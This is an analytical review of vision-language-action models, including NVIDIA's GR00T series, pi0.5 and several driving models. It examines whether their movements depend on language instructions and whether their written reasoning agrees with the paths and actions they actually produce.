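| Date | March 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026, early access |
| Backbone | Eagle-2 | Eagle 2.5, tuned further | Cosmos-2B variant | Cosmos-Reason2-2B |
| Layer the action module reads | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Trained part of the backbone | Vision encoder | None | Top four layers, in pre-training | Vision encoder, in NVIDIA's fine-tuning example |
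| Language following with two fruits | 46.6% | 93.3% | No rate in the announcement | No rate in the announcement |

*GR00T N1.5* (2025) reports that NVIDIA froze the entire backbone in both pre-training and fine-tuning, including the vision encoder, which was trained for N1. The layer number in the table comes from the settings of a third-party fine-tune on Hugging Face (2026). Those settings also turn the vision encoder's training back on, so a robot running a model derived from N1.5 may not have NVIDIA's original backbone.

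NVIDIA tested language following with a humanoid robot, the Fourier GR-1. Two fruits lay on a table, and the instruction named the one to put on a plate. The requested fruit was equally likely to be nearer the left hand or the right. N1 took the requested fruit 46.6 per cent of the time, and N1.5 took it 93.3 per cent. A robot that ignored the name and picked either fruit would be right about half the time, so N1 did no better than chance. NVIDIA notes that both models consistently put some fruit on the plate, so clumsiness doesn't explain N1's low score.

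The overall success rates, 43.3 per cent for N1 and 83.0 per cent for N1.5, support that reading. If only the requested fruit counts as a success, N1 completed the task in about 93 per cent of the trials in which it chose correctly and N1.5 in about 89 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the right fruit.

How much freezing contributed is less clear. NVIDIA credits it, along with a simpler connection between the vision encoder and the language model, with greatly improving language following. With both architectures trained from scratch, N1.5 scored 93.2 per cent and N1 52.8 per cent on Language Table, a simulated benchmark that requires following instructions. On five simulated GR-1 tasks that also required language, N1.5 scored 54.4 per cent and N1 36.4 per cent. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of freezing, because N1.5 also has a different backbone,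 which NVIDIA tuned to locate objects from descriptions, and because N1's language layers were already frozen.

In the closing discussion, NVIDIA attributes the overall gains to other changes: better object localization, synthetic training data, and an added loss called FLARE. FLARE aligns the model's features with features of future camera frames and, like the flow loss, doesn't score any text.

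A completely frozen backbone failed in Physical Intelligence's tests, but NVIDIA's result shows that one can work. N1.5 may have avoided the failure because its backbone was already better at locating objects. It also had a trained four-layer transformer between the backbone and the action module, which could adapt the frozen features for movement.

N1.6 dropped that transformer. *GR00T N1.6* (2025) reports that NVIDIA instead unfroze the top four layers of the backbone during pre-training. According to the settings on Hugging Face, the action module reads layer 16. The flow loss can't train a layer above the one the action module reads, so the four layers are probably 13 to 16. Training on movements therefore changed layers that the backbone would normally use to produce words.

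NVIDIA had trained N1.6's backbone on reasoning tasks for robots, including next-action prediction, and on general picture-and-text tasks. NVIDIA identifies the backbone as a Cosmos variant in its announcement, but as an Eagle model in the settings file and in *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), which describes a later fine-tuned model.

NVIDIA's announcement of N1.6 gives no language-following rate. NVIDIA writes that following instructions across many tasks is still hard for current VLAs, and that labelling recordings with finer subtasks helps but doesn't yet make instruction following robust. In a README for N1.7, copied on Hugging Face, NVIDIA claims that the model follows language better than N1.6 because its training data includes 20,000 hours of human video, but gives no figure. In its developer guide, NVIDIA reports gains over N1.6 of 10 and 61 per cent on two versions of the DROID benchmark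 and of 2 and 5 per cent on two versions of SimplerEnv. These figures don't separate choosing the right object from handling it well.

NVIDIA usually freezes GR00T's language model, but not always. The fine-tuning example in the developer guide freezes N1.7's language model and trains its vision encoder. In *gr00t ffw sg2 finetune*, a third-party guide in Korean on Hugging Face, the default is to freeze both. The Hugging Face settings for a version of GR00T for surgical robots turn on training for the language model.

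### A reasoning model without its last twelve layers

NVIDIA (2026) announced N1.7 as a "reasoning" VLA. The company says the backbone breaks a task into parts, reasons over several steps and produces "high-level action tokens". The complete backbone can reason in words. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* describes it as a reasoning vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, built on the open model Qwen3-VL.

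But GR00T doesn't run the complete backbone. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for running the model on NVIDIA's robot computer, the loading software removes the top 12 of the 28 text layers. The features from layer 16 go through four layers of self-attention and then to a diffusion transformer with 32 layers. As in π0, the optimised version computes the keys and values for these features once per chunk.

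The "action tokens" are therefore most likely feature vectors, with no written subtask like π0.5's for an observer to check while the system runs. The first 16 layers may still encode something useful about the order of steps without expressing it in text. NVIDIA's developer guide also credits N1.7 with better performance on long tasks through "task- and subtask-level decomposition", which may refer to more detailed labels in the training data.

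An engineer could attach the original language head directly to layer 16. But that head was trained on the output of layer 28, so it might produce poor text even if the features at layer 16 were good. To get a fluent answer, the engineer would have to run the complete Cosmos-Reason2 alongside the robot.

### Asking the backbone about the next movement

Suppose a bystander gives the complete backbone the robot's camera image and instruction and asks what the robot will do next. The answer might be "The robot will pick up the apple with its left hand." How much would the bystander learn from that answer?

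The following is an inference from GR00T's design, not an experimental result. If the robot told a bystander what it was doing, the sentence would come from the backbone, a language model that was never trained to describe the action module's movements. The backbone receives neither the finished movement nor the noise from which the action module starts, so its description would be an informed guess based on the scene and the request.

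Such a guess could often be right. If there is only an apple on the table and the instruction is to pick it up, almost any competent model would predict the movement. Training on next-action prediction, as in N1.6, could improve the guess, because the backbone would learn what robots typically do in such scenes. But it would still be predicting the behaviour of the robots in its training data, so its predictions would be least reliable when this particular robot has an unusual habit or makes a mistake, which is when a bystander most needs a warning.

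Bjorck and colleagues told GR00T N1 to pick up a red apple and place it in a basket, with the apple to the left of the robot's hands. After pre-training, the robot took the apple with its left hand, passed it to the right and put it in the basket, although its motion was jerky. After post-training on recordings that used only the right hand, it failed the task. The language layers and the instruction were the same in both cases. Only the vision encoder could have changed the backbone's answer about which hand the robot would use, and its training had no objective for getting that answer right.

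A fine-tuning experiment with N1.5 separates language from action even more clearly. In *Modality-Augmented Fine-Tuning of Foundation Robot Policies for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation*, Park, Kee and Oh (2025) adapted the model to another humanoid, the Unitree G1, in simulation. They froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only small networks that connect the model to the robot's joints. The original model never put an apple in a bowl, but after standard fine-tuning it succeeded 48 per cent of the time. Because the vision encoder and language model were unchanged, they would produce the same answer to the same question about the same image before and after fine-tuning, even though the robot's performance had improved.

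The two-fruit test allows a rough estimate of how often the backbone's sentence would match the robot's movement. If the backbone simply restated the instruction, turning "put the apple on the plate" into "the robot will put the apple on the plate", its sentence would name the right fruit whenever the robot followed the instruction. The sentence and the movement would then agree on the fruit 46.6 per cent of the time for N1 and 93.3 per cent for N1.5. The same sentence would have gone from useless to fairly reliable because the robot had become better at following instructions, and the bystander could have made the same prediction by reading the instruction.

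A simple, direct test would be to ask the complete backbone which fruit the robot will take and compare the answer with the fruit it picks up. For N1, an experimenter could also keep the linear layer from the detection loss and record the position it predicts. Suppose the backbone answers "apple" but the hand takes the pear. If the predicted position is on the apple, then the features located the right fruit and the action module didn't use that information. If the predicted position is on the pear, the error was probably already in the features that the action module received.

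## How the training mixture decides whether motion needs language

GR00T N1 chose between two fruits at chance level even though the instruction named one of them. A robot can learn a fault like this from its training recordings, however well its architecture connects words to movement. If every recording with an open drawer shows someone closing it, the image alone is enough to predict the movement, and a network that ignores the instruction can reach the same training loss as one that uses it.

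### When the picture gives away the task

Suppose 95 per cent of the scenes in a dataset allow one task and 5 per cent allow two equally likely ones. A policy that ignores language picks the right task in all of the unambiguous scenes and half of the ambiguous ones, or 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 97.5 per cent of the time. Using the instruction could add at most 2.5 percentage points. Ignoring it raises the token loss by an average of 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. Training therefore gives the policy some incentive to use the instruction, but a weak one compared with the incentive to fix, say, a clumsy grasp that raises the loss in every scene. On a test where every scene allows two tasks, the same policy would score 50 per cent.

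Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, call this a vision shortcut and express it in terms of information. With v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement,

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the images are known. The left side is how much of that uncertainty the movement removes. In the example, the remaining uncertainty is zero bits in 95 per cent of scenes and one bit in the other 5 per cent, so the recorded movements can carry at most 0.05 bits of information about the instruction on average. The bound applies to the recordings. A trained network could still respond to words in scenes that don't require it, but doing so would hardly reduce the loss.

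The same applies to a subtask that the model writes itself. If the demonstrators always took the nearest dish, the model can predict both the subtask label and the reach from the image, so it can learn both without connecting them.

### Training a robot without instructions

To test how much of a task a model can infer from images, Lian and colleagues trained a model with a Qwen3-VL backbone and a GR00T-style action module on images alone, and compared it with the same design trained normally. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the vision-only model succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time and the normal one 47.8 per cent. With 50 trials per task, the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so much of the gap could be chance. The vision-only model did slightly better on the six tasks that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, at 54.0 against 50.3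 per cent, but much worse on tasks that start with an object on a plate, at 42.0 against 58.5 per cent.

In three of the LIBERO benchmark's four suites, each scene corresponds to a single task. In the Goal suite, the scene alone does not determine the task, because the same objects in the same places can go with several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove.

| LIBERO suite | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
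|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

The experiment by Lian and colleagues supports the claim that the pictures were often sufficient without the instruction, which is narrower than their conclusion that standard models often ignore language. Results from a model trained without instructions can't show whether a model trained with instructions uses them. The 97.4 per cent score on the Goal suite shows that ordinary training does teach a model to use the instruction when the recordings require it.

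In their third test, Lian and colleagues trained a vision-only model and a normal model on two collections of real recordings, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal. The vision-only model reached an action loss of 0.13 and the normal model 0.08. They call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 60 per cent higher. The vision-only model almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. They treat this as their key evidence that a policy can fit its training data through visual shortcuts and then fail elsewhere. But the normal model scored 55.2 per cent in SimplerEnv, which suggests that it had learned to make some use of the instruction.

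*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that several released VLAs, though trained with instructions, kept high success rates on LIBERO after the experimenters removed the instruction. When the experimenters gave a new instruction in a familiar scene, the robots' grasps landed around both the requested object and the object from the training task. The models still responded to language, but the familiar object also influenced where the arm moved.

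### Making the instruction worth reading

The remedy in LangForce starts with 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, which Lian and colleagues add to the backbone's input. The action module receives only the backbone's hidden states at those positions. Each position in the backbone can attend only to earlier ones, so the order of the sequence determines what the queries can encode. Queries placed after both the image and the instruction have access to both, while queries placed after the image but before the instruction have access only to the image. Training uses both orders, and the robot runs with the queries last.

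An extra term in the loss is meant to reward movements that reveal which instruction the robot received:

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

If the image alone gives the instruction a probability of 0.5 and the movement raises it to 0.9, the term is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the image alone gives it 0.95, the term can't exceed about 0.05. Scenes that make the task obvious therefore contribute little.

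The implementation doesn't quite match this derivation. Lian and colleagues use the queries from the image-only order in place of the movement. The hidden states of these queries are a function of the image, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. A stop-gradient also holds the second part of the term constant, so in practice training pushes the model to predict the instruction from the image through the queries. That may still help, but the equation describes a different effect.

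LangForce raised the average success rate in SimplerEnv from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent over 480 trials, and on RoboCasa from 47.8 to 52.6. On a real arm with four vegetables in one scene, so that only the instruction identified the target, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. With a red block, a colour missing from the demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 2. The extra term accounts for only 5.2 points of the 11.3-point gain in SimplerEnv. Adding the queries alone raised the score to 57.5 per cent, and training with both orders but without the term raised it to 61.3.

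Another approach is to amplify the instruction at run time with classifier-free guidance, which π0.7 uses for speed and quality labels. *Habilis-β* (2026), from Tommoro Robotics, describes a model whose action expert first learns from unlabelled recordings of people operating a robot to play with objects. Later training hides the instruction in some examples, so the model can predict a velocity with or without it. Guidance amplifies the difference between these two predictions. If the model could infer the task from the scene during training, there may be no difference, and then no guidance weight can make the instruction matter. In Habilis-β, stronger guidance also tended to make the robot faster and more aggressive, so the difference reflected more than the choice of task.

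A robot whose movements depend strongly on words may still not understand them. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a coffee-making test that recombined positions, such as top and bottom, with colours, such as red and blue. GR00T N1.6 went for the right target on every instruction that named a position, but on only 5 per cent of those that named a colour. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the colour word must have affected the robot's movement. According to the paper, "red" had come to trigger a downward movement wherever the red object was.

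*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) also describes this pattern, in which instructions retrieve familiar trajectories, and warns that stronger language conditioning does not necessarily help a robot reach the current target. Such a model could easily mislead an observer who measures only how far the arm moves. Changing "blue" to "red" in its text might move the arm a long way, which would suggest that the motion depends on the text, even though the arm goes to where the red cup stood during training.

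### What π0.5 trained on

π0.5 has a much broader mixture than these benchmarks. In the first training stage, 97.6 per cent of its examples did not come from mobile robots doing household tasks, although such tasks are what Black and colleagues tested it on. That figure isn't the share of language data, because it combines web data with recordings from other robots.

| Source | Contents | First stage | Second stage |
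|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robots | About 400 hours of household tasks in about 100 homes | Yes | Successful episodes below a length limit |
| Fixed arms in homes | One- and two-armed robots in a wider range of homes | Yes | Successful episodes below a length limit |
| Laboratory robots | Many robot types and tasks, plus the open OXE recordings | Yes | No |
| Subtask labels | Text for each step, with boxes around relevant objects | Yes | Only for recordings from many environments |
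| Web data | Captions, picture questions and object locations | Yes | Yes |
| Verbal steering | Subtasks that expert users chose for a running robot | No | Yes |

Black and colleagues removed some of these sources and retrained the model. Removing either the laboratory recordings or the fixed-arm recordings significantly reduced the robot's progress on household tasks and made it follow language less well. Removing both reduced task progress further. The laboratory robots differ from the mobile ones in body and surroundings, so their recordings must have taught the model something more general than how to tidy a particular kind of room. They may also have weakened the correlation between scene and task, but the experiment doesn't test that.

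Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to average task progress, but it made the robot significantly worse at picking out unfamiliar objects by name. The test objects were a funnel, a pill bottle, a lighter, a grill lighter and safety goggles, and the training set contained no objects from these categories. Black and colleagues suggest that web data teaches the model what such words refer to. Little of this showed in progress on the household tasks because tasks such as putting dishes in a sink depend mainly on handling skills. Progress did fall noticeably on putting an item in a drawer, which involves a broad range of objects.

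The comparison of subtask sources showed that web data also affected the sentences π0.5 writes. Some of the errors with unfamiliar objects may therefore have come from the text rather than from the reaching motion.

Another comparison suggests that web text and subtask labels contribute less to language following than one might expect. Black and colleagues trained a version of π0 only on robot actions, represented both as FAST tokens and as continuous movements. This version followed instructions only slightly less often than π0.5. The original π0, which had no movement tokens, was far behind both, a gap that Black and colleagues attribute to the tokens. How a model learns movements can therefore affect its use of language more than the amount of text in the training mixture does.

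### Three numbers that all go by the name of ratio

Papers on co-training often give a ratio of language data to robot data, which can be measured in examples, tokens or loss weight. A batch of 100 examples might contain 10 pictures with 200-token captions and 90 robot recordings, each with a 5-token subtask and a movement of 50 FAST tokens. The whole batch would then have 6,950 tokens.

| | Captions | Subtask words | Movement tokens |
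|---|---|---|---|
| Examples that contain them | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all tokens | 29% | 6% | 65% |
| Share if each caption token counts a tenth | 4% | 9% | 87% |

If the loss is a plain average over tokens, captions have almost three times as much influence as their share of examples, while subtask words have very little, although they occur in nearly every example. If the trainer first averages the loss within each example, the captions' influence falls to 10 per cent, which matches their share of examples. Down-weighting the caption loss reduces their influence further without removing any pictures.

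Published recipes define the mixture ratio in different ways. *Rho* (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research model trained on 90 per cent robot data and 10 per cent vision-language data. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) describes a model that writes its actions as text and is trained on batches with half the samples from each type of data. *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an objective that adds a token loss for language and a flow-matching loss for movement with equal weights. The first loss is a log-probability and the second is a squared error, so equal weights don't make their gradients equal, and this even split isn't equivalent to an even split of samples.

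The number, length and weight of captions do not directly control whether the movement depends on text. In GR-3, vision-language examples train only the backbone. Increasing any of these may keep the language head fluent, but it leaves the robot recordings unchanged. If 95 per cent of the recorded scenes allow only one task and the rest allow two equally likely tasks, a policy that ignores language will still choose the right task in 97.5 per cent of them. Raising the share of ambiguous scenes from 5 to 50 per cent would lower its accuracy to 75 per cent and make the average penalty for ignoring language ten times as large, even without captions.

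After robot training, Lian and colleagues' ordinary model could no longer hold a conversation and answered a mathematics problem with repetitive gibberish. They then trained the language head directly by adding a loss for predicting the instruction from the picture. The model's text became fluent again, but its content came from the robot data. It answered a question about large language models with an instruction to pick up some broccoli, and one about VLAs with "VLA is a blue cloth". Success in SimplerEnv rose only from 55.2 to 56.9 per cent. Lian and colleagues point out that such a loss can even strengthen the shortcut, since it rewards the model for guessing the task from the scene.

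As the long-term solution, they recommend collecting more recordings in ambiguous scenes. For a model that writes subtasks, the equivalent would be to record the same counter several times, with the dishes taken in a different order each time, and to label each step.

### Language in training, silence at run time

Training on text can also improve a robot's movements even if the model generates no text when the robot runs. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), at the carmaker Li Auto, built a framework called VLAFlow to compare training objectives using the same backbone, action expert and roughly 5,000 hours of robot recordings. One version trained only on movements, while another, MindLPI, also learned to write a description of each recorded movement, with a loss weight of 0.1. They dropped the description loss when they fine-tuned the model for each benchmark, and the deployed model generates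 no language, to avoid the delay.

They tested both versions on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the familiar LIBERO tasks in seven ways.

| Pre-training | Altered instructions | All alterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.9% |
| Movements only | 75.4% | 68.8% |
| Movements only, frozen backbone | 86.6% | 74.9% |
| Movements and descriptions (MindLPI) | 84.6% | 72.3% |

Training with the descriptions raised success under altered instructions by 9.2 points over training on movements alone. But freezing the backbone during pre-training did slightly better without descriptions, so much of the benefit may come from preserving what the backbone already encoded. The score may also overstate language use, because a policy that ignores its instruction would still pass if an alteration changed the wording but not the task.

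A second experiment shows that the content of the descriptions mattered. Xia and colleagues shuffled them within each batch, so the model saw the same sentences but usually with the wrong movements. Success fell from 72.3 to 65.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus and from 65.6 to 47.1 per cent on one set of SimplerEnv tasks. Training the model to write arbitrary text therefore can't replace descriptions that fit the movements, although, as they acknowledge, wrong descriptions may also do harm.

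Adding a stop-gradient between MindLPI's action expert and its backbone lowered the LIBERO-Plus score to 45.8 per cent. This agrees with the Wall-OSS comparison but conflicts with the one by Driess and colleagues. MindLPI's backbone seems to have learned something from the movement errors that it did not learn from the descriptions.

Fine-tuning continued to change MindLPI's movements, and sometimes the robot's whole action format, but no longer trained the model to describe those movements. If someone prompted the finished model to describe its next movement, it would have to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning. A model of this kind may move well partly because of language and still describe its movements poorly.

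Other studies have varied the kind of text rather than its amount. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) found that varied vision-language data and recordings from other robots substantially improved language following and performance on unfamiliar tasks, but didn't change performance on familiar ones. That fits the shortcut argument, since a robot may not need the words in familiar scenes. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) kept the robot data and training budget fixed and compared several additions. Captions helped most on LIBERO-Plus, but even adding text without pictures or movements gave better results than robot data alone. Such text can't teach an action expert which movement goes with which word, so the gain probably came from better preserving the backbone's features, as the paper also argues.

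These comparisons measure what the robot does, not whether its movement matches a sentence it wrote. Lian and colleagues come closer to covering both in their test of LangForce's extra language loss, since they report the robot's success and show samples of its text. But they tried only one version of that loss and didn't compare the text with the movements. None of these studies plotted text-action agreement or text dependence against the share of language in training. If the shortcut argument is right, adding language might barely change text dependence unless it came with robot scenes that allowed more than one task.

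## Four driving models tested by editing their written reasoning

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea measured text dependence and text-action agreement in four driving models that write out their reasoning before computing a path: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's words matched its path far more often than either Alpamayo model's did, but its path depended less on what the words meant.

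In all four models, the written reasoning can affect the driving path. Manalu and colleagues excluded another driving model, OmniDrive, because its planner doesn't take the written reasoning as input. If an edit had little effect in their tests, the model made little use of the existing connection between its reasoning and its path.

### Three routes from words to path

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts words and movement in one sequence. It adds 2,048 action tokens to the vocabulary of an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Each token represents a short movement of the car as a change in position and heading. In difficult scenes, the model writes out its reasoning before it produces action tokens. It describes the scene, names the important objects, predicts what other road users will do and chooses an action. In simple scenes, it writes a short fixed phrase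 instead of the reasoning. The model's inputs are camera images, the car's speed and recent actions, and a navigation instruction such as "Turn Left".

The Alpamayo models have a separate action expert that reads the written explanation along with its other inputs. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first model, describes a design based on knowledge insulation, including its stop-gradient. The expert uses flow matching to produce an acceleration and a curvature for each of 64 steps of 0.1 seconds, and a simple vehicle model turns these numbers into a path. The backbone also learns to write the trajectory as 128 tokens, but the car doesn't use them because writing them takes about 222 milliseconds, while the expert takes only 9. Writing the 40-token explanation takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds for the whole computation.

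According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models differ only in their later training. The version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested learned only from recorded examples. Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs for the same scene, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

*ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) passes the language model's reasoning to the planner through a single vector. The language model answers a series of questions about the scene and then produces a special planning token, whose hidden state is that vector. It can contain information from the images, the driving history, the questions and the model's own answers. The planner maps the vector to a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, in a space of possible manoeuvres and decodes a path from it. In training, the planner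 also maps the recorded path to a bell curve, and the loss penalises the difference between the two curves. ORION has no stop-gradient at this point, so errors in the path also train the language model.

### One edit, worked through

One of the test sentences is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, first classifies the decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and direction (left, straight or right). Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrites the sentence so that the car nudges right because the truck is blocking the left side. It also paraphrases the original sentence.

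The experimenters replace the original sentence with each version and have the driving model compute a new path. They keep the same images, recent car motion and random seed, which fixes Alpamayo's starting noise.

Suppose the original path lies 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 metres to the left of straight ahead at four points. With the rewritten sentence, the path is straight ahead at the first point and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 metres to the right at the other three. The two paths are therefore 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.2 metres apart, or 0.65 metres on average. If the paraphrase moves the path by 0.1 metres on average, the change in meaning accounts for the remaining 0.55 metres.

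To judge whether 0.55 metres is a large shift for a given model, Manalu and colleagues also blank the camera images and measure how far the path moves. If blanking the images moves it 3.3 metres, editing the reasoning has about 17 per cent of that effect.

The score doesn't record the direction of the change, so it would still be 17 per cent if the word "right" had sent the car the same distance further to the left.

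The experimenters changed the decision in two other ways, by negating it with a fixed template and by inserting the decision sentence from another scene. Two further edits removed the meaning, one by replacing the text with a string of full stops of the same length and the other by deleting it.

### Which edits moved the path

Manalu and colleagues ran the tests on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a dataset with written annotations for driving scenes, and on 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, a collection of real drives published by NVIDIA. Their results, as percentages of the shift caused by blanking the cameras, are as follows:

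| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 |

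A negative value means that the edit moved the path less than the paraphrase did.

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more when their written reasoning was deleted or replaced with filler than when it was edited to state a different decision. Manalu and colleagues report averages of 15.65 and 3.26 per cent, respectively. These averages seem to count AutoVLA twice, once for each dataset. Weighting the two models equally gives about 13.7 and 2.9 per cent, so the conclusion still holds.

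AutoVLA is more sensitive to the meaning of its reasoning than the averages suggest, since rewriting the decision moved its path by 8.3 per cent on one dataset and 10.1 per cent on the other. Its strong reaction to deletion may also have little to do with lost information. In training, either full reasoning or the short fixed phrase came before the action tokens. A string of full stops, or nothing at all, matches neither format, and unfamiliar input alone may make a model behave oddly.

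The edits that changed the decision also replaced more text in some models than in others. For the Alpamayo models, they replaced the whole explanation. For AutoVLA, they replaced only the block that gives the reason for the action, so the scene description and the list of important objects could still support the original decision. For ORION, they replaced the justification that follows the recommended action, which suggests that the recommendation stayed in place. If ORION's text still recommends stopping and only the next sentence calls for driving on, even a planner that relied heavily on the text might stop. Differences in the edits could therefore explain part of the difference between the models.

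Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model to react strongly to all three changes of meaning. Manalu and colleagues measured its largest response at 19.46 per cent and take this as a sign of weak coupling. But that percentage is relative to the effect of blanking the cameras, which is an extreme comparison. After subtracting the effect of the paraphrase, the rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. It is also not a driving fault for a model to keep its path despite a false sentence about a clearly visible truck. A low score limits how well the text explains the path, whether or not the path is good.

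Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed the path barely more than rewording it did. The expert apparently gets most of what it needs from the images and the car's motion, so the model's own sentence adds little, but a sentence that contradicts the scene can still change the path. π0.5 behaved similarly, doing well without a written subtask and badly with one written by GPT-4. The effect seems to depend a good deal on which sentence is inserted, which may also help explain why, in the earlier experiments on Alpamayo-1.5, prescribed manoeuvres barely changed the path but an invented pedestrian made the car brake.

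### The decoupling hypothesis

According to Manalu and colleagues' summary of an earlier study, Song and colleagues trained their own driving models with and without written reasoning, camera images and textual priors (information the model receives as text). Planning could remain strong without the reasoning or the images, but it got worse without the textual priors. Song and colleagues proposed the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which treats written reasoning as a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of the plan.

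Manalu and colleagues object that this experiment compares different trained models. A model trained without reasoning can learn to get the same information elsewhere, so its good performance doesn't show that a model trained with reasoning ignores that reasoning. Editing the reasoning that a trained model writes avoids this problem.

ORION's results come closest to what the hypothesis predicts, though the reservation about how much of its text the edits replaced still applies. Alpamayo-1.5's results don't fit a strict version of the hypothesis, because changing the meaning of its text changed its path under all three edits. A weaker version could still hold for Alpamayo-1.5 in ordinary driving, where the text usually repeats information the expert can already get from the images.

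### Stated direction and actual path

Manalu and colleagues measured agreement by taking the scenes in which a model's unedited text committed the car to going left or right, then checking which side the path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Scenes with a stated side | Path ended on that side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 187 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
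| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 66 | 89.2% | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 59 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 71 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |

ORION named a side too rarely to be scored. The Alpamayo models' text predicted the side about as well as a coin toss would have. Alpamayo-1.5's text was right in 45.8 per cent of 155 scenes, which is consistent with chance because it is only about one standard error (4 points) below 50 per cent.

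Agreement and dependence therefore rank the models in opposite orders. On PhysicalAI-AV, the three edits that changed the reasoning's meaning moved the path by an average of 17.4 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5, 6.7 for Alpamayo-R1 and 5.3 for AutoVLA. AutoVLA's text is thus the best guide to where the car will go, although editing the text changes the path most in Alpamayo-1.5.

A path can change with the meaning of a text and still end on the stated side only half the time, possibly because the two tests cover different parts of the movement. The edits could change the decision about speed, direction, or both, while the agreement test covers direction alone. If a sentence changes from "stop" to "keep going", the endpoint can move many metres along the road without moving sideways. Alpamayo-1.5's text might therefore influence speed but have little effect on steering. This is a guess, because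 Manalu and colleagues don't report the effects on speed and steering separately.

### Curves and small nudges

Whether a path ends to the left or right is a crude measure of what the car did. Suppose a car travels 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, at 10 metres per second, on a road that bends gently to the left with a radius of 500 metres. Following the lane takes it about 4.1 metres (64²/(2 × 500)) to the left of its original heading. If it also moves half a metre to the right within the lane to avoid a parked van, it ends 3.6 metres to the left. The text "nudge right" would be correct, but the test would count it as a contradiction.

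Temporary manoeuvres cause a similar problem on a straight road. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset, and an out-of-lane nudge as a brief crossing of the line and return to the original lane. A car can complete either within 6.4 seconds and end up near the centre of its lane, where a difference of a few centimetres changes which side the test records. The training labels also describe the car's first action after the moment of decision, while the test uses its final position.

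Road curves alone don't easily explain a gap of 0.01 metres between the two medians. If roads bend left and right equally often whichever side the text names, half-metre nudges that last until the end of the path should still put the medians about a metre apart. Nudges that end earlier could produce a gap near zero even if every sentence is right, but lane changes and turns at junctions couldn't, because they leave the car several metres to one side. If the Alpamayo scenes are mostly lane changes and turns, the models' words are a poor guide to direction.

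Manalu and colleagues do not report correcting for road curvature or breaking down the results by size or type of manoeuvre. AutoVLA's gap of 7.06 metres suggests that its reasoning names a side mainly when the car makes large movements such as turns, for which the endpoint test works well. On PhysicalAI-AV, its reasoning named a side in 74 scenes, fewer than half as many as Alpamayo-1.5's. The agreement test therefore differed in difficulty between models even on the same dataset.

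The existing edits would allow a fairer test. In scenes where the edit replaces "left" with "right", an experimenter could compare the two paths with each other rather than with straight ahead. If the path ends 4.6 metres to the left with the original text and 3.6 metres to the left with the edited text, it has moved a metre to the right, as the edit requires. The curve is the same in both paths, so it cancels out. Measuring the largest sideways difference along the paths, not just the difference at the end, would also catch nudges that end early.

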